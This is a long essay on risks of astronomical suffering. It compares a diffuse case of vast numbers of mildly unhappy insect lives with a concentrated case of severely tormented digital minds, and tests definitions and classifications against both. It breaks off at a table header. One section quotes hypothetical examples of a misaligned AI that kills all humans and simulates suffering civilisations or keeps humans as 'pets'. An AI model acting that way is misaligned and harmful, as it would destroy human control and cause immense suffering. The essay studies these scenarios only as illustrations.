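# Risks of astronomical suffering: severe suffering and vast numbers of mildly negative lives

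## What s-risks are, and two ways suffering can become vast

A risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will contain suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's past. The sufferers could be people, animals, or minds that run on computers, if such minds are possible. Discussion of s-risks mostly concerns the far future, because only a civilisation with much more energy and room than ours could produce that much suffering. Factory farming is the nearest thing to a precedent. Baumann (2017) argues that it arose because people wanted meat, industrial methods made it profitable to produce in bulk, and people were indifferent to the animals' suffering, not because anyone wished to hurt them. The possibility that something similar will happen across many planets is an s-risk, as is the possibility of cruelty or warfare on that scale.

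### Where the idea came from

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Tomasik asked whether settling space would increase or reduce total suffering. He thought it could increase suffering if settlers carried wild animals to other planets, where most of the young would die soon after birth, as they do on Earth. Scientists might run simulations so detailed that the creatures inside them feel pain, and large computing systems might contain parts that themselves suffer. He also considered ways settlement could reduce suffering, such as the philosopher David Pearce's "cosmic rescue missions", in which probes would travel to other planets and relieve the suffering of wild creatures there. Tomasik had doubts about these missions because nobody has yet found such creatures, and because it is easier to scatter capsules that start life than to send probes that look after it.

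His final estimate was a probability of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. This is a personal judgement, not based on a model. It covers only suffering, so a reader could accept it and still favour settling space because of the happiness it would also bring.

Five years later, in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term and compared the idea with the better-known one of existential risk. The paper came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that mainly studies s-risks and was then called the Foundational Research Institute. Althaus and Gloor argued against the habit of treating the long-term future as a choice between extinction and utopia, since humanity could survive and the result could still be terrible.

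### How s-risks differ from existential risks

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Althaus and Gloor objected that this definition groups an empty future together with a future full of misery, although many people would think the misery much worse.

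Their example shows that astronomical suffering can occur without an existential catastrophe. In it, a future has 10^35 happy individuals (a 1 followed by 35 zeros), and some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. There is then one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, so humanity has lost almost none of its potential, and the event is not an existential catastrophe. Yet the unhappy beings outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by about a hundred trillion to one. Conversely, if everyone died painlessly and nothing sentient came after, that would be an existential catastrophe without astronomical suffering. Some outcomes are both. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, a wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of an AI that kills all humans and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations.

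Whether s-risks are a subclass of existential risks therefore depends on what "potential" means. Daniel's *S-risks*, a 2017 talk for newcomers, presents them as a subclass but allows an exception. Someone might regard a universe three quarters full of happiness and one quarter full of suffering as humanity's full potential, and then an s-risk would have occurred without an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks no future with so much suffering could fulfil that potential will not accept the exception.

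Disaster shelters make it more likely that there will be a future, but as Daniel points out, they do little to change how that future goes. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering therefore has less reason to build them than someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction.

### Suffering, net negative lives and the simple total

In this literature, suffering is experience that feels bad to the one who has it, and its intensity is how bad it feels at a given moment. To judge a whole life, one also needs to know how long the suffering lasts and what good things the life contains. A net negative life contains more bad than good for the being who lives it, so it is worse for that being than no life at all. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses a simple scale on which a predominantly happy life is +1, never existing is 0 (the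 zero point), and a predominantly unhappy life is −1.

Sotala and Gloor offer some evidence for the claim that welfare can fall below zero. In one survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, a majority rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed as worse than death. The patients were mostly judging conditions they imagined, as Sotala and Gloor concede, but in countries that permit voluntary euthanasia some people have acted on similar judgements. This shows that people think some states are worse than death, but not that any patient's life as a whole was net negative. Hens in battery cages are a better example of a net negative life, because their bad conditions last for most of their lives, and Daniel takes it to be a common view that it would be better not to bring them into existence.

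A life can include severe suffering and still be net positive, for example if a few terrible weeks interrupt decades of contentment. A life of slight hunger and slight cold, with even slighter pleasures in between, is net negative even though none of its suffering is severe. Much of the disagreement about s-risks comes from this distinction.

The simplest way to measure the suffering in a possible future is to multiply:

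simple total = number of net negative lives × average value of each such life

Ten lives at −1 and a thousand lives at −0.01 both come to −10. The sum leaves out happy lives, so a large negative total is compatible with an even larger amount of happiness. The sum also relies on the assumption that harms to different beings add up. Philosophers call this aggregation, and many reject it, at least when some of the harms are tiny and others are extreme. If we do accept multiplying the badness of each life by the number of lives, the total can be enormous either because each life is very bad or because there are a great many lives.

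### How many beings there could be

About 100 billion people have lived so far. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated how many are still to come in several scenarios by multiplying how long humanity might last by how many lives each century could support. If humanity lasts a million years on Earth with a population of about 11 billion, there will be roughly 10^14 future lives. If it spreads through the Solar System, the available energy limits its population. The Sun puts out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, which Newberry estimates could support about 2 × 10^19 lives a century, or about 10^27 over 2.5 billion years.

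Physics sets the outer limit. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, marks off the "affectable universe", the region that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever influence, from the regions it can only observe. Newberry puts around 20 billion galaxies inside it. His estimates for the main scenarios, rounded to the nearest power of ten, are these:

| Extent of settlement | Biological lives | Digital lives |
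|---|---|---|
| Earth (lasting about a million years) | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| Affectable universe | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Newberry weights the scenarios by how likely they seem and arrives at an expected total on the order of 10^30 lives. This is an average, and nearly all of it comes from the largest scenarios, so it is not the number of lives that will probably exist. It is still fairly hard to get a small average, because even someone who gives full settlement of the Solar System a one-in-a-million chance should expect about 10^21 lives.

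Digital minds make the numbers much larger because a computer could in principle support a mind on far less energy than a human body and its food supply need. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that tens of millions of galaxies may be within humanity's reach. Newberry's method gives a rough check on the first figure. He assumes that a digital mind uses about 20 watts, as a human brain does, and that 1% of the Sun's output is available, which gives about 10^23 minds. Using all of the Sun's output would give about 10^25.

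Daniel says that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow that a computer could feel something in principle, but this doesn't show that any particular machine would. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) tries to forecast numbers for the coming decades in two ways, by going through possible uses one at a time and by using trends in chip production. It avoids having to decide which AI systems can feel by counting those with observable traits such as agency and personality. These systems are candidates for moral concern, but the paper leaves open how many of them could suffer.

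The Doomsday Argument is a purely statistical objection to all these figures. If 10^30 people are still to come, we are among the very first people ever to live, which seems an extraordinary coincidence, whereas our place in the birth order would be unremarkable if the future were short. Newberry replies that a larger total population also makes it more likely that any given observer exists at all. On one common way of doing the calculation, this exactly cancels the argument's effect, but the reply depends on a disputed principle. His other, seemingly stronger reply is that birth order gives at most a starting estimate, which we should then revise using evidence about energy, lifespans and space travel.

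None of this shows how many of the lives would be bad. Some prominent members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, reportedly expected future happiness to exceed future suffering by a million to one. Althaus and Gloor, who report this estimate, thought it far too optimistic. But even if only one life in a million were net negative, 10^30 lives would include 10^24 net negative ones, or ten trillion for every human who has lived so far. Tomasik similarly argues that because life on a planet captures only a tiny part of its star's energy, a civilisation that captured much more could run vastly more minds. Total suffering would then probably rise unless suffering among those minds were exceedingly rare.

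### The diffuse case and the concentrated case

Two imaginary futures help illustrate the dispute. Their figures are invented and chosen to make the totals match.

In the **diffuse case**, insects live on 10^10 planets for 10^6 years. Each planet has 10^19 insects alive at any time, and a new generation replaces them every year. That makes 10^19 × 10^6 = 10^25 insect lives per planet, and 10^35 across all the planets. Each life is slightly net negative, at −0.001, or a thousandth as bad as the predominantly unhappy life that scores −1. The simple total is 10^35 × −0.001 = −10^32.

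In the **concentrated case**, 10^30 human-like minds suffer severely. Each life has a value of −100, a hundred times as bad as the predominantly unhappy life, so the simple total is again −10^32.

| | Diffuse case | Concentrated case |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Insects | Human-like minds |
| Number of lives | 10^35 | 10^30 |
| Value of each life | −0.001 | −100 |
| Simple total | −10^32 | −10^32 |

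The diffuse case has 100,000 insect lives for every human-like mind in the concentrated case, and each of those minds is 100,000 times worse off than an insect. Either future would fit in one galaxy. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, ten times the number of planets in the diffuse case, and the concentrated case would take up about 100,000 stars at 10^25 minds per star. The diffuse case is also far beyond anything in Earth's past. It has about 25 million times as many insect lives as a single planet would have had if it had kept 10^19 insects alive for 400 million years, which is roughly how long Earth has had insects.

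The diffuse total, however, is more sensitive to small changes in the value assigned to each life. If an insect's life were worth +0.001 instead of −0.001, the diffuse case would contain no net negative lives, and its total would be +10^32, an enormous good. Changing the value of each life in the concentrated case by the same amount would barely affect its total.

Writers disagree about whether both cases are s-risks. An earlier version of the LessWrong entry described filling the universe with "mildly unhappy experiences" as an s-risk, though probably not a fate worse than death, and a later version replaced the mild suffering with severe suffering. There are three main views. On the first, a vast total amount of suffering is enough, so both cases count. On the second, the suffering must be severe, so only the concentrated case counts. On the third, the suffering must be large compared with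 the other suffering we should expect in the future, so either case might or might not qualify.

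## How s-risks are classified

Researchers sort s-risks by what causes the suffering, by whether unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, and by how the outcome relates to extinction and other catastrophes. The concentrated case (severe suffering) and the diffuse case (vast numbers of mildly negative lives) have equal simple totals, so trying to place both in a scheme is a good way to test whether it takes intensity into account.

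### By cause

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) divides s-risks into incidental, agential and natural ones, and later guides use the same division. Baumann offers his examples as informed guesses and thinks that together they might make up only a small part of the s-risks we face.

In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product of something an agent does for another reason. The agent may not care about the suffering, or may dislike it but be unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. Factory farming fits this description, but Baumann does not count it as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds the example of slavery. Except when punishing people, slaveholders generally did not set out to cause suffering, but they gave their victims little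 or no moral consideration. A future civilisation could treat digital minds the same way if it needed them for computing work. It could also run harmful experiments on them, or fill its games with characters that feel pain.

In an agential s-risk, someone causes the suffering on purpose. Baumann's examples include sadism, hatred of another group and the desire for vengeance, all of which war tends to strengthen. DiGiovanni cites research on four malevolent traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism) that tend to occur together. People who enjoy cruelty may therefore also be unusually eager for power and good at manipulating others to get it. Vengeance doesn't require such an unusual personality, since many people feel that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation would require. A stable dictatorship with advanced technology could act on that feeling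 on a huge scale.

A natural s-risk involves no powerful agent. Baumann's example is wild animals suffering from hunger, disease and predation on many planets. He worries less about natural s-risks than about the other kinds, because nobody has observed life beyond Earth and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering to appear. DiGiovanni leaves the possibility more open, because the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could sustain life, and the absence of visible alien civilisations does not rule out animals living on them.

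Writers draw the line between incidental and agential s-risks in different places. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists indifference to other groups among the causes of agential s-risks, but Baumann treats it as typical of incidental ones. Baumann's version is clearer, since otherwise factory farming would count as both. Threats are harder to classify, because someone who threatens to torment millions of minds unless a rival surrenders may take no pleasure in their pain. Baumann still classes such threats as agential, with good reason, since they work only because the victims would suffer, whereas a factory farm would produce just as much meat if the animals felt nothing.

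Baumann also separates known s-risks, which we can already describe, from unknown ones, which we can no more imagine than medieval scholars could have imagined the atomic bomb. An unknown s-risk can have any of the three causes. For instance, we might discover that the universe already contains vast natural suffering that we had not recognised. He also divides s-risks by who suffers: humans, nonhuman animals or artificial minds. Most of his examples concern animals and artificial minds, because he thinks people are more likely to neglect them. He sets aside suffering that nobody could prevent, such as suffering in a region of the universe too distant to reach. But he notes that some decision theories suggest we might have an effect even there, if the decisions of beings in that region correlate with ours.

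In the original 2018 version, Baumann also distinguished s-risks by action from s-risks by omission, a division that his 2022 update leaves out. Settlers who released animals on a lifeless planet would cause suffering by action. If a civilisation found suffering animals already living there and did nothing, although it could help them, it would be responsible by omission. DiGiovanni suggests that it might do nothing because it doesn't care about the animals, has other priorities, prefers to leave nature undisturbed or fears making things worse.

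Nothing in the division by cause determines how intense the suffering is. Both cases could come about in any of the three ways:

| Cause | Diffuse case | Concentrated case |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | Settlers bring insects along when they make other planets habitable | Scientists run detailed simulations of the worst periods of human history |
| Agential | Someone stocks planets with insects because they want the insects to suffer | A dictator torments vast numbers of digital copies of his enemies |
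| Natural | Insects evolve on ten billion planets without anyone's help | Human-like beings evolve on many planets and live in constant agony |

The definitions allow all of these, though some are far-fetched, especially a sadist who creates only insects whose lives are barely worse than nothing. An insect's life would be worth −0.001 whether settlers had brought its ancestors to the planet or they had evolved there. The cause can still be evidence about intensity, since a sadist would presumably aim for severe suffering and an indifferent agent has no reason to aim for any particular level. Baumann's size requirement concerns only the amount of suffering, so both cases meet it if mild suffering adds up.

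### By the balance of happy and unhappy lives

Sotala and Gloor describe three types of outcome, regardless of cause. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population suffers terribly at some time, and the population is so large that this fraction suffers far more than everyone in Earth's history combined. The vast majority may still be happy. In a net suffering outcome, people whose lives are mostly suffering outnumber people whose lives are mostly happy at some time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy outnumber the happy among all the people who will ever live.

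A century in which 20 billion people have unhappy lives and 10 billion have happy ones is a net suffering outcome. It is also a pan-generational net suffering outcome if every later century is just as bad, but not if a trillion happy people live afterwards. A galaxy with 10^35 happy inhabitants and 10^25 in torment is an astronomical suffering outcome, but not a net suffering outcome or a pan-generational one.

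If unhappy lives are much shorter than happy ones, an outcome can be pan-generational even if the unhappy are never in the majority at any one time. A world that always contains 100 happy people, who live for a century, and 50 unhappy animals, which live for a year, has 100 happy lives and 5,000 unhappy ones over a century. This matters for insects, which rarely live long. Sotala and Gloor define the three types in terms of "people", but they also apply them to simulations of wild animals, so they evidently do not mean only humans.

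The two net types depend on proportions and have no minimum size. A universe containing only three unhappy people and two happy ones would be a net suffering outcome, but it would fall far short of the astronomical scale that Sotala and Gloor require of an s-risk.

These types also don't account for intensity. Sotala and Gloor explain them with their simplified scale, which has no values between 0 and −1, so a slightly net negative life, if it counts as predominantly unhappy, scores the same as a life of torture. Suppose one population of 100 has 51 lives worth −0.001 and 49 worth +1, and another of the same size has 49 lives worth −100 and 51 worth +0.001. The simplified scores total −2 for the first and +2 for the second, so only the first is a net suffering outcome. Yet the actual values sum to about +49 for the first and about −4,900 for the second.

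This weakens one of Sotala and Gloor's claims about classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible surplus of happiness over suffering. Sotala and Gloor think classical utilitarians might accept an astronomical or net suffering outcome for the sake of greater happiness elsewhere, but would want to avoid a pan-generational one under all circumstances. The second part follows only if happy and unhappy lives are about equally intense. A classical utilitarian would welcome the first population of 100 even if nobody else ever lived.

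If every net negative life scores −1, only the number of lives matters, so the diffuse case counts as 100,000 times worse than the concentrated case. If we instead round −0.001 to 0, the diffuse case contains no bad lives.

Only the concentrated case fits the astronomical type, because Sotala and Gloor's summary of that type requires "hellish" suffering. The human-like minds meet that condition, but no number of the insects would. Whether either case is a pan-generational net suffering outcome depends on who else exists. If nobody else does, both are. If there were also 10^33 happy lives, the insects would still be in the majority but the human-like minds would not. With 10^40 happy lives, neither group would be in the majority, and the diffuse case might then belong to none of the three types.

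### By scope and severity

*Existential Risks*, the 2002 paper by Bostrom that defined the term, arranges risks in a grid by scope, the size of the group at risk, and intensity, how badly the risk would affect each member. It treats probability as a third dimension. The grid has two levels of intensity, "endurable" and "terminal", and an existential risk is both global and terminal.

Sotala and Gloor argue that if there are fates worse than death for a person, there may be fates worse than extinction for a civilisation. They therefore use a further level, "hellish". Bostrom had included this word in a 2013 version of his chart but had given no examples of it. The two grids combine as follows:

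| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash | Long torture followed by death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide | (no example) |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Human extinction | A global hellscape |

This scheme does take intensity into account, and the concentrated case clearly belongs with the global hellscape. ("Global" is too small a word for either case, and Sotala and Gloor chose "net" for their outcome types partly to avoid suggesting a single planet.)

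The diffuse case is harder to classify. Because each insect suffers only mildly, the case seems to belong in the "endurable" column, with the thinning of the ozone layer. Later versions of the grid add a milder column, "imperceptible", but IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* argues that an imperceptible harm is just an endurable one that people barely notice. On that view, the extra column would make little difference here.

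There is, however, a case for classing the insects' lives in the diffuse case as worse than "terminal". Someone who has lost a car still has a life worth living, whereas each insect's life is slightly worse than no life at all, even if no moment of it is hard to bear. The columns work well for harms to people who already exist and have something to lose, but less well for beings whose whole lives are net negative, because the classification then depends on whether we judge the worst moments or the life as a whole. If we judge by the worst moments, extra insects can increase the scope of the diffuse case but can never make it hellish.

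### By overlap with extinction and other catastrophes

The entry on s-risks at LessWrong divides existential risks according to whether humans go extinct and whether there is immense suffering. Its examples all involve a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend:

| | Humans go extinct | Humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| Immense suffering | The AI kills everyone and simulates many suffering alien civilisations | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
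| No immense suffering | The AI kills everyone | The AI keeps humans as "pets", which limits their growth without causing immense suffering |

The concentrated case belongs in the top row, and its column depends on what happens to humanity. The diffuse case belongs in the bottom row because the entry now defines s-risks by intense suffering. Ten billion planets of slightly unhappy insects, with no humans left, would be in the same cell as a universe in which nothing feels anything.

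The entry treats all s-risks as existential risks, so the table has no cell for an s-risk that is not existential. Michael Aird, writing as MichaelA (2020) in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, considers this a mistake, and equally a mistake to treat the two kinds of risk as entirely separate. Aird uses "catastrophe" for the bad event and "risk" for the chance that it happens.

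His first diagram covers existential catastrophes, which he defines, following Ord, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It divides them into extinction and "failed continuation", in which humanity survives but never recovers from a collapse or a dystopia. The second diagram adds global catastrophes, which seriously damage human well-being around the world. He borrows a loose definition that would include an event that killed 10 million people but not one that killed 10,000. The third diagram shows how suffering catastrophes overlap with the other two kinds.

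A permanent world dictatorship that kept billions of people in slavery-like conditions would be both a suffering catastrophe and an existential one. If an AI killed everyone and then ran vast simulations full of suffering beings, that would be a suffering catastrophe, an existential catastrophe and a global catastrophe. A contented society might spread suffering wild animals to other planets without seeing anything wrong with it. That would be a suffering catastrophe and probably an existential one, but not a global one, because it would involve no great loss of human life or wealth.

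MichaelA speculates that even human extinction could count as a suffering catastrophe if there are suffering beings elsewhere whom humans could otherwise have helped. This is close to Baumann's idea of an s-risk by omission.

How much suffering catastrophes overlap with existential catastrophes depends on values. One reader asked why a decision to lock in vast nonhuman suffering should count as failed continuation, and MichaelA answered that such a future is probably far from the best humanity could achieve. On a sufficiently suffering-focused view, any future that did not almost completely eliminate suffering might be an existential catastrophe, in which case almost every suffering catastrophe would also be existential. His initial definition of a suffering catastrophe requires the amount of suffering to be vast but not severe, so it covers severe suffering concentrated in fewer lives and,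 if mild suffering adds up, mild suffering spread across vast numbers of lives.

Whether the two cases are also existential catastrophes depends on what else the future contains. Althaus and Gloor's example for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a future with 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones, illustrates this. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value against a future in which humanity dies out immediately and painlessly.

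If each happy life is worth +1 and the unhappy beings suffer as severely as the minds in the concentrated case, at −100 each, they reduce the value of the future by only one part in a hundred million. Each unhappy life would have to be worth −10^10 to cancel out the happiness. Althaus and Gloor add that humanity would have achieved even more if the 10^25 unhappy beings had been happy too. Counting that missed happiness, at +1 for each life, would increase the loss by only one part in ten billion of the future's value.

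The same arithmetic applies to the diffuse and concentrated cases. Alongside 10^35 lives worth +1 each, either case would subtract 10^32, a thousandth of the total. That would be an immense amount of suffering but a small fraction of the future's value. If either case replaced the happy lives, all of that value would be lost and the future would be worse than an empty one. Only the total matters in this calculation, so the two cases are always rated equally bad.

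Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torment will reject the calculation, and may regard the case of the 10^25 beings as a worse catastrophe than extinction. Greaves recognises a related difficulty with several of her definitions, which use extinction as the benchmark for how bad an existential catastrophe must be. This benchmark works only if early extinction would be enormously bad. People who give very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to think so, and would need a different benchmark.

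She also points out that just after a totalitarian takeover, nobody could be certain that it was permanent, so nobody could be certain how much value it had destroyed. Partly for this reason, she then considers definitions based on the future's expected value. Under such a definition, an event that made astronomical suffering very likely could be an existential catastrophe even if the suffering never occurred.

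In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, Knutsson (2025) treats astronomical suffering, extinction, personal disasters and the failure to create positive value as separate kinds of purported disaster. He considers them in relation to one another because measures to reduce one risk may increase another.

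## The view that the total amount of suffering is enough

On the broadest view of s-risks, any future with enough total suffering counts as an s-risk, however mildly each being suffers. So the diffuse case of 10^35 insects is an s-risk for the same reason as the concentrated case of 10^30 human-like minds.

### The early definition and its revisions

Early definitions of s-risks support this view. LessWrong Wiki's *Suffering risk*, an early version of the LessWrong entry, defines them as risks that the far future will bring an astronomical amount of misery, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Althaus and Gloor had used the same phrase in 2016, although the Center on Long-Term Risk now compares the suffering with what else we should expect in the future. The early definition requires a vast amount of suffering but doesn't specify how bad any one being's experience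 must be.

That may have been an oversight. The first writers on s-risks mostly had misery in mind. In his 2017 talk, Daniel kept the phrase about Earth's past but added "severe" before "suffering", perhaps only to spell out what he thought everyone meant. Even so, a definition by scale alone is still in use. *S-risk*, a topic page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, describes an s-risk as one "involving the creation of suffering on an astronomical scale".

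The LessWrong entry later gained a paragraph on hyperexistential risks, which are risks of fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. Its editors wrote that clearly not all s-risks are hyperexistential, because "tiling the universe with mildly unhappy experiences" would be an s-risk but very likely not a fate worse than death. A later edit put "intense" before "suffering" in the definition, replaced the mildly unhappy experiences with "experiences of severe suffering", and reversed the conclusion, so that arguably all s-risks are hyperexistential. The revision history is on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research that shares the entry.

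These changes can be dated only roughly. A copy of the LessWrong entry last edited by the user eFish on 25 April 2021 already includes the word "intense". The old wiki's text lacks the mild example, and the Alignment Forum history of a companion entry shows no edits on the new platform before July 2020, so the example was probably added no earlier than that summer. If so, it lasted less than a year.

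A single word added to the entry therefore meant that the diffuse case no longer counted as an s-risk. But a wiki is only evidence of how people use a term, and whether they should count mild suffering depends on the argument for doing so.

### The argument for counting the insects

The argument has four steps:

1. A slightly net negative life is bad.
2. The badness of different beings' lives adds up.
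3. Nothing caps the sum, because each further life adds as much as the one before.
4. So a large enough number of slightly net negative lives is worse than any fixed total, including all the suffering in Earth's past.

If each life has a badness of *b* and the total to exceed is *T*, more than *T*/*b* lives are enough. With *b* at 0.001 and *T* at 10^32, it takes more than 10^35 lives. If each life were only a millionth as bad as a predominantly unhappy one, it would take more than 10^38. As long as *b* is greater than zero, some finite number of lives is enough. Physics limits how many lives there can be, but the diffuse case would fit in a single galaxy.

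A slightly net negative life is bad almost by definition. People can doubt that insects have such lives, or that they feel anything at all, but the case of vast numbers of mildly negative lives assumes that they do.

The assumption that badness adds up is more controversial. One commenter on Daniel's talk noticed that the idea of an s-risk seems to depend on it, and asked whether this was a typical position. The best reply is that the concentrated case depends on it too. None of the human-like minds in that case needs to be worse off than the most unfortunate people in history. The case is astronomical because there are 10^30 of them, and anyone who thinks this makes it far worse than one person's torment is already adding up harms to different beings. Similarly, factory farming is a much bigger problem than one badly kept hen because there are so many hens. Supporters of the broad view apply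 the same reasoning to insects with slightly bad lives.

This reply doesn't settle the matter, because adding suffering of the same severity is different from adding mild suffering until it outweighs severe suffering. The early definition requires the second. "All suffering that has existed on Earth so far" includes torture, famine and slow death from disease, so the insects' slight discomforts must together be worse than all of that. Someone could agree that 10^35 slightly bad lives are far worse than 10^25, and that 10^30 tormented minds are far worse than one, but deny that any number of slightly bad lives could be worse than all the suffering in Earth's history. Philosophers have long argued about whether this position is tenable, but someone who holds it can reject the fourth step without dismissing s-risks.

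The remaining assumption, that the total has no cap, also matters. Suppose we counted the insects on the first planet in full, those on the second planet half as much, those on the third a quarter as much, and so on. Ten billion planets would then count for less than two planets counted in full. This rule is hard to justify, because a hungry insect on one planet is just as hungry whether or not there are insects on a distant planet, and nothing about the insects themselves determines which planet should come first.

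### How a future can be very bad when nobody in it suffers much

On the broad view of s-risks, "astronomical" describes the total suffering of a population and need not describe any individual's life. Similarly, a government can owe trillions although each citizen's share of the debt is modest. In the diffuse case, every insect has a life worth −0.001, which is much better than the life of a hen in a battery cage.

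This explains how the LessWrong entry could call a universe of mildly unhappy experiences an s-risk but not a fate worse than death. People usually keep the phrase "a fate worse than death" for agony or despair, and nobody in that universe would face either. But a life made up entirely of mildly unhappy experiences is net negative, and therefore slightly worse than no life at all, and a universe with vast numbers of such lives could be far worse than an empty one. In the diffuse case, the simple total is −10^32, compared with 0 for an empty universe.

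Someone might object that we should judge a future by its average life or its worst life instead of its total. By either measure, the diffuse case would be no worse than a single insect with a life worth −0.001, and so nowhere near an s-risk. But an average can improve when more people suffer. Suppose a hundred people have lives worth −100 each, and another hundred come into existence with lives worth −99. The average rises to −99.5, although twice as many people are now in torment. Looking only at the worst life avoids this result, but then the second hundred people make no difference. The total falls by 9,900, which seems much closer to the truth.

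These examples show that numbers matter when the suffering is severe. To apply this to vast numbers of mildly negative lives, we again have to assume that mild suffering adds up in the same way.

### Comparison with Earth's own insects

Earth has had insects for a very long time, so their lives are part of the past suffering that an s-risk must vastly exceed. A rough calculation assumes that 10^19 insects have been alive at any time for 400 million years, with one generation a year:

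10^19 insects × 4 × 10^8 generations = 4 × 10^27 lives

4 × 10^27 lives × −0.001 = −4 × 10^24

The diffuse case, at −10^32, is 25 million times as bad.

The popular figure for the number of insects alive at any given time is about 10^19, or ten quintillion, as given in Smithsonian Magazine's *Earth Might Be Home to 20 Million Insect Species*. This is probably too high for insects in the strict sense. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) combined about 7,000 measurements from about 500 sites and scaled them up by type of habitat. It estimated that the soil contains about 10^19 arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders, mites and woodlice. The true number could be half or twice that.

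More than 95% of these animals are mites, which are related to spiders, or springtails, which are close relatives of insects. That leaves at most about 5 × 10^17 others, including about 5 × 10^16 ants. Above-ground arthropods add few more, although Rosenberg and colleagues had much less data on them. So 10^19 is a reasonable figure for all small land arthropods, but perhaps twenty times too high for insects alone.

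If 5 × 10^17 insects were alive at a time, Earth's past would contain 2 × 10^26 insect lives, with a total of −2 × 10^23, and the diffuse case would be 500 million times as bad. However, the diffuse case has 10^19 insects per planet because that was taken to be Earth's number. Correcting both figures returns the ratio to 25 million.

In fact, the number of insects per planet makes no difference to the ratio as long as it is the same on Earth as elsewhere. The same is true of the number of generations a year, which varies a lot between species, and of the value of each life. What remains is a comparison of how many planets have insects and for how long:

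| | Planets | Years | Planets × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's past | 1 | 4 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^8 |
| Diffuse case | 10^10 | 10^6 | 10^16 |

The figure of 400 million years is also an assumption, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it. If insects had existed for 500 million years, the diffuse case would still be 20 million times as bad as Earth's past. The assumption that insect numbers have stayed steady is less certain, but even if they had averaged ten times today's number, the ratio would be 2.5 million.

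One more planet like Earth would not be an s-risk by this standard. If settlers brought insects to a single lifeless planet and left them there for 400 million years, the insects' suffering would equal that of Earth's insects so far, not vastly exceed it. "Vastly" has no exact meaning, but Baumann's requirement of several orders of magnitude suggests a factor of at least a thousand. A thousand such planets would reach that factor in 400 million years. Ten billion would match Earth's past total in about two weeks and reach a thousand times that total in 40 years.

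Counting insects therefore makes it possible for insects to produce an s-risk, but it also means that other beings would have to suffer more in total to produce one. Even if each of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far had been as badly off as the minds in the concentrated case, at −100 each, their total would be −10^13. The total for Earth's insects, at −4 × 10^24, is 400 billion times as large.

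This has some awkward results. Suppose a dictator torments 10^20 digital minds, a billion for every human who has ever lived, and each life is worth −100. The total is −10^22. If we count only human suffering in Earth's past, this is clearly an s-risk. If we count insects too, the total is only a four-hundredth of what Earth's insects have already suffered, which is far too little to be an s-risk. Althaus and Gloor's example for the Center on Long-Term Risk, in which an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings, has a similar problem. If each life is worth −1, those beings would suffer only two and a half times as much as Earth's insects have, or about fifty times as much with the lower estimate of insect numbers.

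Someone who holds the broad view could answer that Earth's past only determines where the label "s-risk" begins, and that a total of −10^22 is terrible whatever we call it. That is fair, but it makes the label less useful. If the early writers wanted a term for outcomes so bad that preventing them should be a priority, they would hardly have wanted it to exclude the torment of 10^20 minds because the suffering of Carboniferous insects had raised the threshold.

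### Gross and net suffering

On the broad view, an s-risk can come true even in a future where happy lives vastly outnumber unhappy ones, as they do in Althaus and Gloor's example.

Some people use the term "s-risk" differently. In *Question about terminology for lesser X-risks and S-risks*, an online discussion, someone who has done research on reducing s-risks says they have no perfectly clear definition, but generally use the term for astronomical suffering that is bad enough to make the value of the whole future negative. In this usage, factory farming by aliens would become an s-risk once the suffering outweighed the good in other beings' lives.

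One advantage of this usage is that every s-risk is a risk of something worse than an empty universe. But it also means a future could stop being a suffering catastrophe because more happy people came into existence somewhere else, even if nobody helped those who were suffering.

The early definition refers to "suffering", which could mean all the bad experiences in a life or only what is left after subtracting the good ones. Suppose each insect in the diffuse case has suffering worth 0.011 and pleasure worth 0.010. Its gross suffering is 0.011, but the net value of its life is −0.001. We can therefore measure the suffering in a future by adding up all the gross suffering, by adding up the net values of only those lives that are net negative (which gives the simple total), or by taking the balance of all good and bad.

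The table applies these measures to four imaginary futures. The happy lives in the third future are worth +1 each and contain no suffering. Each life in the fourth is also worth +1 but contains 0.01 units of suffering, mostly from headaches.

| Future | Gross suffering | Net negative lives only | Balance of the whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
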